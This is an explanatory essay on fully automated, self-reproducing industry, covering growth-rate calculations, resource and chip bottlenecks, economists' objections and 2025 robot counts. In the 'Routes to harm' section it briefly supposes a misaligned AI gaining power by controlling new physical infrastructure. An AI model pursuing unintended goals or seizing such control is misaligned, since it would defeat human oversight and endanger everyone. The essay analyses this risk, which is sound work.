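# Mass automated manufacturing as a source of catastrophic and destabilising risk

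## What mass automated manufacturing is and how it could cause harm

Automated manufacturing is production in which software-directed machines do work that people used to do. Factories have moved towards it for decades, one task at a time. Some researchers now ask what would happen if machines did everything, from mining ore and generating power to constructing buildings and assembling robots, with no human labour. Industry could then grow as fast as its machines could make more machines. The usual name for this prospect, an "industrial explosion", comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper defines the term as rapid and possibly accelerating growth of physical production once robots can build robots and factories.

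The main worry is that whoever controlled such an industry might gain military and economic power faster than others could respond, which might lead to war, domination or mass killing. Other researchers expect slower growth or a benign result, and several of those who describe the dangers also expect very large material benefits.

### Three levels of automation

Some individual factories already run with few people in them. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, uses its own robots to machine parts for new ones. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes machining that runs unattended through nights and weekends, although workers still assemble some heavy parts alongside robots. The company first attempted full automation at a sheet-metal plant, opened in 2000, where robots cut, bend, weld and paint metal to make cabinets for robot controllers. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*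 says the plant's latest renewal, begun in 2022, aims for long hours of operation with "minimal staff". Engineers call such a plant a dark factory because robots do not need the lights on. According to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, the Chinese electronics firm Xiaomi has automated 81% of one phone production line, and people still supervise and maintain it.

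A dark factory cannot grow by itself. To double its output, the owner has to buy more machines, steel, chips and electricity, and people work in the mines, mills and power stations that supply them.

A self-reproducing industry would be a set of mines, power plants, factories and robots that can together make more of all their own parts without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar think it unlikely that any individual robot will copy itself. They picture an array of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, where only the whole collection could reproduce.

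Nobody has built a self-replicating factory, but engineers have sketched one in some detail. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. The seed would use only local materials and established processing techniques, and would grow into a facility able to build duplicates of itself. The main difficulty was what the team called closure, the system's ability to provide every material, part and assembly technique that its own operation requires. The team proposed to search the design repeatedly for gaps and close them. Even a small gap can limit growth. If each copy of the factory needs a few kilograms of imported chips, the outside supplier has to double its deliveries every time the number of factories doubles, and the supply of chips soon limits how fast the factories can multiply.

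Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed production of large objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler contrasted it with "bulk technology", his term for everything from flint-knapping to chip-making, which handles atoms in large groups. Drexler published a technical design in 1992, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) summarises. Small organic molecules enter in solution, a mechanism sorts and orients them, and ten stages of progressively larger machines join them into progressively larger components. The cycle takes roughly an hour and produces an object of about one kilogram and 20 centimetres. The system remains a design. Small things are quicker to build than large ones (bacteria, for example, double within hours), so machines on this scale might multiply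 far faster than ordinary factories.

### Doubling times, and why labour holds growth back

Doubling time is how long a quantity, such as the number of robots or industrial output, takes to double. If it stays constant at *T* years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) over *t* years. Small differences in *T* produce very large differences in the result.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Output of a country two years ahead of an equal rival |
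|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | 1.3 | 1.06 times the rival's |
| 6 years | 12% | 3.2 | 1.26 times the rival's |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 | 4 times the rival's |

An economy that grows at a little under 3% a year doubles in about 25 years. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy would double in roughly one year. The figure of 1,024 is arithmetic and not a forecast, since ten doublings in a row would run into limits of energy, politics or demand that the formula ignores. Much of the strategic concern comes from the differences shown in the last column. A two-year lead is barely noticeable in today's economy, but with annual doubling it becomes a fourfold advantage in everything that factories make.

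Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that output does not already double every year because labour is limited. A country can manufacture as many machines as it likes but cannot manufacture workers, and a second lathe is of little use to a workshop with one machinist. There is therefore little point in building far more factories than the population can staff. People in the United States instead consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

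Suppose each unit of industrial capital can produce *a* units of new capital a year, owners devote a share *s* of this output to building more capital, and a fraction *d* of the existing stock wears out each year. The stock then grows at the rate *g* = *sa* − *d* and doubles in about 0.69/*g* years. With a fixed workforce, *a* falls as capital accumulates because each worker has more machines to run, and growth from investment alone eventually stops. Economists therefore usually attribute long-run growth to new ideas. If robots can do the work, however, the workforce is part of the capital stock and grows with it. *a* then no longer falls for this reason, and owners have a good reason to raise *s*. Growth continues at a steady exponential rate even without new inventions. If robots also become easier to make with experience, *a* rises and each doubling takes less time than the one before,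 which is what "possibly accelerating" refers to in the definition.

Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate make it possible to quantify this reasoning. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry, such as how much electricity aluminium producers buy and how much aluminium aircraft manufacturers buy. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates this rate from input-output tables and data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

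All of this requires machines that can replace workers, and the argument relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder writes that current systems are not close to it. He also argues that robots would follow soon after AGI, because industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than humans for over half a century and have lacked only a competent controller. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI systems to direct human workers first, for example by watching through a phone's camera and giving each person advice in real time. They expect fully autonomous factories next and molecular manufacturing last.

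### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on self-reproducing machines in 1948 and 1949 and, according to Freitas and Merkle, first published on them in 1951. He wanted to answer an old objection to the idea. A machine seems to need a complete description of itself to make a copy, but that description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

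Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains how a machine can copy itself without an infinite regress of descriptions. In the example, a constructing machine *M* floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of simple parts: switches, girders, sensors, and elements that grip, cut or weld. *M* carries a tape that describes *M* but not the tape itself. It first follows the tape as instructions, collecting the parts it needs and assembling a second *M*. It then makes a blank tape, copies the description onto it without interpreting it, and attaches it to the new machine. Because *M* copies the description directly, the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself.

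This was a result about logic. Burks points out that the parts are far too unlike real physics and chemistry for the result to inform engineering, and the lake already contains everything that a real factory would have to mine and refine. But von Neumann also had practical aims. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, reports that he wanted devices that could perform arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce. The von Neumann growth rate comes from his separate work on expanding economies, which today's calculations combine with the older idea of machines that build machines.

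NASA's lunar study examined which functions a replicating factory must perform and whether lunar soil contains the materials it would need, engineering questions that von Neumann had left aside. Drexler then applied the idea at the molecular scale. His main evidence that this could work was that living cells already contain a molecular machine that follows a stored program, the ribosome, which builds proteins. He also warned about what such technology could do if hostile people used it or if it got out of control.

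Forethought's 2025 note starts from ordinary factories and robots, rather than the exotic devices its predecessors required, adds AI good enough to run them, and examines how fast the whole system could grow. The note describes itself as rough research and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. A later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, estimates that the topic gets about 1% of the attention given to the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI.

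### Routes to harm, and the main replies

The most direct danger is that one state overtakes all the others. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses the term in its title to mean a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until rivals can no longer catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

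A rival that sees this coming may start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later. Promises may not avert the war, because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Theorists of conflict call this a commitment problem. The expectation of such a shift in power may be harmful even if it is mistaken. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage drives an all-out race, and that the race itself endangers national security.

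Automated industry could also make weapons very cheaply and in very large numbers. A large arsenal would take few workers to build. It would also take few soldiers to use if the weapons were autonomous, meaning that they select and attack targets without further human action. A small state, or a small group within one, could then kill on a scale that previously required an army.

Within a country, the same machines could free rulers from depending on the population. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could put every state in the position of one that lives on oil revenue.

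The controller might also be a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Davidson and Hadshar note that many of the ways such a system could seize power involve control of new physical infrastructure. Faster industrial growth would make this possible sooner.

Critics have disputed each of these arguments, starting with the premise of rapid growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine reasons for doubt, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that most of them are unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

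Leads may also erode, because rivals can imitate, invest and move resources. In RAND's simulations, they catch up under a wide range of conditions. Defence would scale as well, since a factory that can make attack drones can also make interceptors and spare parts. Frelinger and Mueller therefore recommend resilience and deterrence over trying to win the race outright.

Finally, the gains from automated manufacturing might be shared. Binder estimates that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone on Earth could live as wealthy Americans do now, and he regards the obstacles as political. His estimate covers only what could be produced, and the owners of the machines might not choose to use them that way.

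### Why the evidence is indirect

No self-reproducing industry exists, so researchers cannot observe how fast one doubles or how governments react to it. They have to rely on indirect evidence, and each kind has gaps. Input-output calculations show how fast industry could grow with present production methods if labour were free, but not whether anyone will build the system. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on an online forum similarly objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. Factory records describe what robots do today, in supply chains that still employ many people. The history of war production shows how quickly states have converted industry to making arms, but always with human workers. Models of competition identify the assumptions under which a lead lasts. Theories of preventive war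 are based on rivalries in which power shifted over years or decades. Molecular manufacturing has no working system to test, so researchers rely on expert judgement. Economic studies of who gained from earlier waves of automation concern machines that replaced some workers and left others in demand.

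## Calculations of how fast automated industry could grow

Two sets of calculations put the doubling time of a fully automated industry at roughly a year. Davidson and Hadshar use a few national totals, while Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses detailed US input-output tables. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both assume that machines can do all the work, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

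### Estimates from a few totals

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a speed for each of their three stages. AI that directs human workers might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Fully autonomous factories could then copy themselves about once a year, and molecular manufacturing might eventually do so in days or weeks. The one-year figure is the most important for the near term because the only new technology it assumes is the AI to run the factories.

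They reach that figure in two ways. The first compares US manufacturers' annual value added with the value of their buildings and equipment. Value added is what firms earn from sales minus what they pay other firms for materials and services, so it includes wages as well as profits. The owner of a factory without workers could also spend the money that would have gone to wages on more machines.

Davidson and Hadshar give US manufacturing's value added as $2.6bn a year and its capital as $5.4bn, but both figures must be in trillions. Manufacturers added $2.28 trillion in 2022, measured in 2017 dollars, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry*. The same agency's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* gives $33.7 trillion that year for the buildings and equipment of all private business, of which $5.4 trillion would be a plausible share for manufacturing.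 Manufacturing corporations alone already held $1.17 trillion of plant and equipment in late 2000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report*. The error does not affect the result because the units cancel: dividing 2.6 by 5.4 gives 0.48, so manufacturers add value equal to their capital in about 2.1 years.

An owner who reinvests continuously would double their capital sooner than that, because the first new machines start producing well before the two years are up. Growth at 0.48 a year means a doubling time of 0.69/0.48, or 1.4 years. If 7% of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

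The other method is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It would do about $263,000 of work in a year and earn back its price in about six weeks.

Six weeks is far too short to be the doubling time of an industry, because each robot also needs a workstation, tools and a building, which must be made too. Davidson and Hadshar correct for factory construction, which brings their estimate back to about a year. Manufacturing totals give a rough idea of how large the correction must be. US manufacturing has $5.4 trillion of capital and roughly 13 million workers, or about $415,000 per worker, nearly 14 times the price of the robot. A robot that took over one worker's place and hours would add about $200,000 of value a year, and would take 2.2 years to repay the cost of itself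 and its workplace. If it could use the same equipment every hour of the year, it would take about six months. The true gain would be smaller, since many plants already run more than one shift.

The six-week figure is also based on today's wages. Once robots were plentiful, the price of labour would fall towards the cost of running a robot, so each new robot would earn less for the same physical work.

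Neither method includes the supply chain. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries. Those industries would have to expand at the same pace, and they have their own capital to replace.

### How an input-output calculation works

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to track these purchases. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the method works in an economy that changes moderately over five years, but nobody has been able to test it on one that doubles every year.

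To illustrate the calculation, suppose a very small economy has one kind of machine and one material, steel. In a year, each machine can either make 2 tonnes of steel or turn 1 tonne of steel into a new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and there is always enough robot labour.

Let a fraction *x* of the machines make machines while the rest make steel. For every machine in the economy, the machine-makers need *x* tonnes of steel a year and the steelmakers supply 2(1 − *x*) tonnes. These amounts are equal when *x* is two thirds. The economy then builds two new machines a year for every three it has, a gross growth rate of 0.67 a year. A tenth of the machines wear out each year, so net growth is 0.57 a year and output doubles in about 1.2 years.

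Any other division of the machines gives slower growth. If half of them make machines, some steel goes unused and the economy grows at 0.40. If nine tenths make machines, steel runs short and growth drops to 0.10. The fastest growth rate the economy can sustain, 0.57, is its von Neumann growth rate. Better technology in one industry has a limited effect on this rate. If each machine could make 4 tonnes of steel instead of 2, the rate would rise only to 0.70, because making machines would take as long as before.

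With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

where *x* now lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* records the materials and services each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel in a car. *K* records the buildings and equipment it needs per unit of output, *D* the replacements for what wears out, and *g* is the growth rate. Consumption does not appear because the economy reinvests everything. For a connected economy, only one value of *g* allows every industry's output to be positive, and that is the von Neumann rate.

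Delays lower the growth rate, and they lower it more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. If each new machine in the example took six months to deliver and install, the machines arriving today would be the output of the smaller economy of six months ago, and growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.44 per year. With a two-year delay it would fall to 0.28, and output would take about two and a half years to double.

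### Binder's results for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 US industries. The purchase data come from 2017 government tables, the most recent at that level of detail. Binder adds official figures for each industry's capital and for how many hours plants run. The calculation assumes complete automation but no other changes to production methods.

Working hours make a large difference. A factory that runs one shift a day leaves its machines idle most of the time, and robots would not need to go home. Binder therefore calculates the rate at four levels of use:

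| How hard plants run | Growth per year if labour is free | With central robot and computing costs | With ten times those costs | Doubling time at central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| "Emergency": around the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
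| Every hour of every week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

The central rate is 0.788 a year before rounding, compounded continuously, so output would multiply by 2.2 in a year and double in ten and a half months. Binder thinks a robot economy would fall between the last two rows, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but equipment would still need to cool. Hard use might wear machines out sooner. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points and the theoretical maximum by about 9.

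The central cost estimates include the $30,000 robot body and the computing needed to control it. Binder assumes that one quadrillion operations a second is enough to match a human brain, an estimate that Joseph Carlsmith published in 2020. A server with eight current chips can do about thirty times that. Because the server can run all year and people work only about 2,000 hours, it could replace more than a hundred workers, for about $425,000 including its share of the data centre. The computing needed to match a brain is the least certain number in the calculation. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the true requirement could be a hundred times the central figure, but Binder's expensive case uses only ten times.

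Within the range of costs Binder tests, the cost of robots and computing has a limited effect on growth, because most of the work of reproducing an industrial economy is putting up buildings and making ordinary machines. In an economy arranged for maximum growth, robots would make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

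The central rate still leaves out several things that would slow growth. Binder brings them in one at a time:

| | Growth per year, emergency use | Doubling time | Growth per year, every hour of the week | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.38 | 0.5 years |
| Add robot and computing costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.26 | 0.55 years |
| Add twice the capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.20 | 0.6 years |
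| Add construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 0.7 years |
| Add consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

The delays in the table average six months for structures and one month for equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually, some of them just before the plant opens. If the delays averaged two years for structures and six months for equipment, the central rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.46.

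Consumption has the largest effect in the table, and it depends on choices that cannot be inferred from production data. Binder's last row uses a standard economic rule for weighing present against future consumption. In a simpler case from his later essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. The goods and services going to people would double at the same rate, so fast growth would not require anyone to live poorly for long.

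Binder found comparable rates for other advanced economies, which suggests that the result does not come from a peculiarity of the US tables. He found no reliable tables for China, whose rate would matter most to an American strategist, but expects it to be somewhat higher because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital. Treating the United States as a closed economy is also a weakness. The calculation assumes that Americans would make imported goods by the methods in the US tables, which contain little information about goods the country hardly makes.

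### The transition from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the United States does not. In the steel example, if only a tenth of the machines made machines and the others could not switch, all new machines would replace worn-out ones and the economy would not grow. A country with many shops, offices and hospitals but few machine-tool makers has a milder form of this problem.

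One way to estimate the delay is to imagine investors putting a fraction *f* of national output each year into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If that sector grows at rate *g* and needs capital worth *c* times its annual output, its output matches the whole of the old economy's after

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gc*/*f*) years.

With *g* at 0.6 and *c* at 3, investing 13% of output, roughly the share of US output that now goes into buildings and equipment, gives 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1% gives 12.5 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds just eight years because growth compounds. Reluctant investors would therefore delay an industrial explosion surprisingly little, provided that a few of them kept investing and nothing outside their sector held it up.

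Binder also models the transition industry by industry, using a coarser, 71-sector version of the tables and keeping present living standards as a minimum. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because so little of the economy makes them now. Electricity grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital per unit of output. With plants in emergency use and no construction delays, utilities double in 2.4 years and again in another 1.4. Realistic delays lengthen this considerably, and Binder concludes that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

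Early in this period, prices of physical goods would probably rise because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. Binder thinks factories might also employ more people for a while. Anyone expecting an explosion to begin with falling prices and mass redundancies could therefore miss its start.

The model starts with mature automation and a planner who directs investment well. Real firms would have to discover which robots work, and some would build the wrong factories. But a country approaching AGI might already have expanded its electricity supply and machine-building. Binder doesn't estimate how much these factors would slow or speed growth, so the four-year figure is best read as the time the physical build-out alone would take.

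### Ores, fuel and heat

Rapid growth would force miners into poorer deposits, where they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests how this would affect growth by raising the capital that mining needs. If all extraction, including oil and gas, needed twice as much capital per unit of output, the central growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.695. If it needed five times as much, the rate would be 0.498, and at twenty times as much, 0.166.

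Most of the loss comes from oil and gas. If they alone needed twice as much capital, the growth rate would fall to 0.730, and if they needed five times as much, it would fall to 0.582. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much capital, the rate would still be 0.751. Binder expects those metals to need two or three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

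Copper may be the metal that most limits growth. Almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines with present designs would mean mining roughly as much again. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% now, and in an economy ten times as large it would be about 0.15%. Somewhere near 0.1%, copper stops forming grains that a mill can separate and is instead locked into the crystals of ordinary rock. Extracting it from there may take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Engineers could avoid much of this demand for copper by switching to aluminium, which already carries the current in most overhead power lines.

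Oil would run out much sooner. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and creating the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in two years.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical essay from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar point about resources in general, arguing that the world does not have enough of the resources it currently uses to produce 30 times today's GDP. This is plainly right for oil but much less clear for metals. The qualification "currently uses" also matters, because an industry that can rebuild itself in a year or two can change its materials in that time.

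Coal and gas could fuel growth for longer, but their emissions would severely damage the climate. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If emissions doubled annually along with industry, people would emit roughly as much in the next five and a half years as they have since 1850. An automated industry that stayed on fossil fuels would be a catastrophic risk even without war or misuse.

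Switching to electricity would slow growth. With projected 2030 costs and emergency use of plants, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.50 per year for an economy that runs on nuclear power and 0.45 for one that runs on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. The doubling times are 1.4 and 1.5 years, before allowing for construction delays or consumption. Binder accepts that four hours of storage would not last through a night, so a dependable solar economy would grow even more slowly unless storage became much cheaper. The table of successive deductions allows for depletion and cleaner energy with a single doubling of mining capital, which seems too lenient for a full conversion to solar power. Binder later states that clean growth at today's costs would mean a doubling time closer to two years than one, which is the safer figure.

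Energy ends up as heat even when it comes from a clean source. People now use about 18 trillion watts. If nuclear plants supplied a hundred times as much, the heat would average 3.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is about the same extra warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Energy use that doubled every year would reach that level in under seven years. Solar panels add less heat, since most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need space. Thin panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 trillion watts, which is between eight and nine doublings above present energy use.

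Annual doubling on Earth could therefore last for perhaps a decade at most. But a tenfold increase in industrial output, which takes a little over three doublings, would already be enough to overturn the military balance.

### Chipmaking equipment

Advanced chips may limit growth more than any mineral. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and it depends on specialised suppliers that would each have to expand too. Some people who otherwise accept the case for rapid growth think it would stall because of the chip supply.

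Binder's main reply is that chips make up a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy, so investors could pay many times the normal price for chip plants and barely affect the total cost. They could also start building extra capacity years before they needed it. Older kinds of chip, which are easier to mass-produce, might be good enough for much of the work.

More spending cannot always shorten a long chain of steps, however. If a lens takes a year to polish and the polishing machine takes a year to build, a tenfold budget buys more lenses eventually but not many more this year. The input-output tables are also poorly suited to finding such delays. Even with 398 categories, they average lithography machines together with far simpler equipment, and Binder accepts that a larger category could hide a bottleneck. The calculation gives good reason to think that chips would not use up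 too much of the economy's output. Whether a few firms could expand fast enough remains an open question for engineers who know those machines.

### Whether growth would speed up

Davidson and Hadshar base their case for accelerating growth on experience curves, the observation that the cost of making many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Suppose each doubling cut the real resources needed to make a robot or factory by 20%, and the first doubling took a year. The second would take 9.6 months, the third would take 7.7 months, and the first ten together would take about four and a half years instead of ten.

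The same arithmetic, continued indefinitely, gives infinitely many doublings within five years, so growth must hit some limit. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for that limit, basing their estimated doubling time of days or weeks for molecular manufacturing on how quickly small organisms copy themselves. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours, but unlike industry, they do not have to build power lines or load-bearing structures such as bridges.

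There is a historical reason to doubt the smooth version of this argument. Binder has run the free-labour calculation on US tables going back to 1947, and the calculated growth rate has more than halved since then. Over seventy years, industrial experience made American industry slower at reproducing itself. Firms were mainly trying to save labour, and they did so by buying more machinery for each unit of output, which lengthens the time the machinery takes to pay for itself.

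If labour became almost free, firms would try to save capital instead, which could make growth faster. They could return to older methods that used less capital, do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs, and build cheap machines that last a few years. A machine built to last 30 years would be wasteful in an economy that grew a billionfold in that time. With changes like these and no new technology, Binder's central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, for a doubling time of four to eight months.

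These faster rates are less certain than the one-year figure from the basic calculation, which describes existing factories. No one can be sure how well a 1947 steelmaking method would fit into a modern supply chain, or how cheaply engineers could build a machine tool that only has to last three years.

### Low forecasts and the assumption of AGI

Most economists expect much slower growth than this. Income per head in the most advanced countries has grown at about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of acceleration, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The report defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. *The Limits to Explosive Growth* says that advanced economies struggle to sustain even 3% growth.

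The best-known low forecast comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he estimated the share of work tasks that AI could profitably take over, multiplied it by the likely savings on each task, and concluded that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this effectively assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for a decade. The estimate may have been reasonable for what 2023 systems could do for the economy, but it doesn't apply to an economy without workers, which Acemoglu did not consider.

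Binder argues that a prediction of slow growth is a prediction that full automation will not happen, "a claim about technology rather than economics". This is a fair reading of Acemoglu's forecast. Binder's own case also depends heavily on his starting assumption, because none of his growth rates applies unless AI can do the thinking in factories, mines and building sites, and robots costing tens of thousands of dollars each can do the physical work at roughly human speed.

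The automation assumption only needs to hold for construction, mining, power and manufacturing, because the growth rate does not depend on whether AI can replace lawyers or babysitters.

Binder argues that robot bodies are already adequate, citing machines that people control remotely. Operators have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and also to build undersea structures and perform surgery. These cases show that a machine can do skilled work when a competent mind controls it. They are weaker evidence on cost, because people used remote machines mostly where nobody could safely or practically go, and so could tolerate slow and expensive equipment.

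### Tasks that stay human

Another objection is that people will keep doing some of the work even if AI becomes very capable. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians as it ever did, while factories need fewer and fewer workers. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call cost disease. As a growing share of spending goes to activities whose productivity improves slowly, they hold back the growth of the whole economy.

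More recent "weak link" models apply the idea to tasks within production. If making something requires twenty tasks, doing nineteen of them infinitely fast can raise output only as far as the speed of the twentieth allows.

Binder replies that workers can move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Suppose 100 people are spread evenly over the twenty tasks, five to each. Once machines do nineteen of the tasks, all 100 people can do the last one, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. At one doubling a year, this takes a little over four years. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last task by then.

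The reply works well if the remaining task is something most people can learn, such as checking finished parts. But if the task is repairing lithography machines and only a few hundred people in the world can do it, the other workers can't help until they have trained for years, and output may hardly grow in the meantime. The effect of weak links therefore depends more on which tasks stay human than on what percentage do. Twentyfold growth followed by a halt would still be a very large change by any historical standard, so weak links that most people can learn to do would limit how far an industrial explosion goes without making its early stages much safer.

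### Physical output and GDP

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Binder counts physical output, meaning tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and machines, and does not convert it into GDP. Economists who forecast growth usually mean growth in GDP, which weights each product roughly by its share of spending.

Suppose people spend 20% of their money on goods and 80% on services that only humans provide. If the quantity of goods doubles in a year and services stay the same, real GDP grows by about 15%. If goods then become so cheap that people spend only 2% of their money on them, doubling the quantity again the next year adds only about 1.4% to GDP.

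Forecasts of modest GDP growth and of factory output doubling every year could therefore both be right about the same country. GDP is the better guide to living standards because it reflects what people value at the margin, but physical output matters more for military purposes, since a shell does the same damage whether it costs $3,000 or $30.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that inventions change the economy only as fast as organisations and institutions adapt to them. The usual example is electric motors in factories. Owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they redesigned whole buildings around many small motors.

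Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He also thinks AI workers would spread less like cars or railways and more like a wave of skilled immigrants, fitting into existing jobs. He notes that people took up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet.

The comparison with immigrants is persuasive for office work, as Binder says, but less so for a steelworks. An office can try a chatbot for free, while a plant owner who lets untested robots handle molten metal risks lives and equipment. New factories designed for robots would avoid the need to convert existing plants, and the investment formula suggests that a small number of them could grow to dominate the economy within about a decade. But they would need land, grid connections and permission to operate, and Binder's faster scenarios assume no regulatory delays.

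Binder argues that deliberate restrictions would shift industrial growth to places without them. If one US state banned robot factories, builders would go to a neighbouring state, and if the United States banned them while China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. This argument about incentives is strongest when many places can get the necessary chips and robots. As long as only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, governments have more control than this argument implies.

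### Whether anyone would want the output

A last doubt is whether demand could keep up with rapid growth. Factories produce things because somebody eventually wants them, and there is a limit to how often people want a new car.

Consumer demand would not run out at once. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings, and people would probably find uses for goods that do not exist yet. But poor people add to demand only if they can pay, and people who had lost their wages might not be able to. Growth driven by consumers could therefore slow well before everyone had enough.

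Investment depends less on consumers. A government that fears its neighbour can keep ordering factories and weapons for as long as the neighbour does, and a firm may expand to keep its position in the market. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equal countries whose industry could grow at a rate of 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the production after two years. A country that would rather use its output for housing might therefore feel compelled to reinvest it. The fastest growth rates in these calculations are thus most likely under intense rivalry, which is also when rapid growth would be most dangerous.

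## What robot factories can do in 2026

The world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. People still make most robot parts, assemble most robots and decide how many to buy, so this slow growth does not refute Binder's central estimate that a fully automated economy would more than double in a year. Factory records are more useful for checking the estimate's assumption that machines can take over all of this work.

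### How many robots there are

Most of the figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a non-profit that represents more than 3,000 organisations, including robot makers. The installation figures below are from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The figures for stocks, meaning robots in use, are calculated from the national shares in IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025).

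| | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | In use at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 2.03 million |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 390,000 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 450,000 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 390,000 |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 280,000 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 4.66 million |

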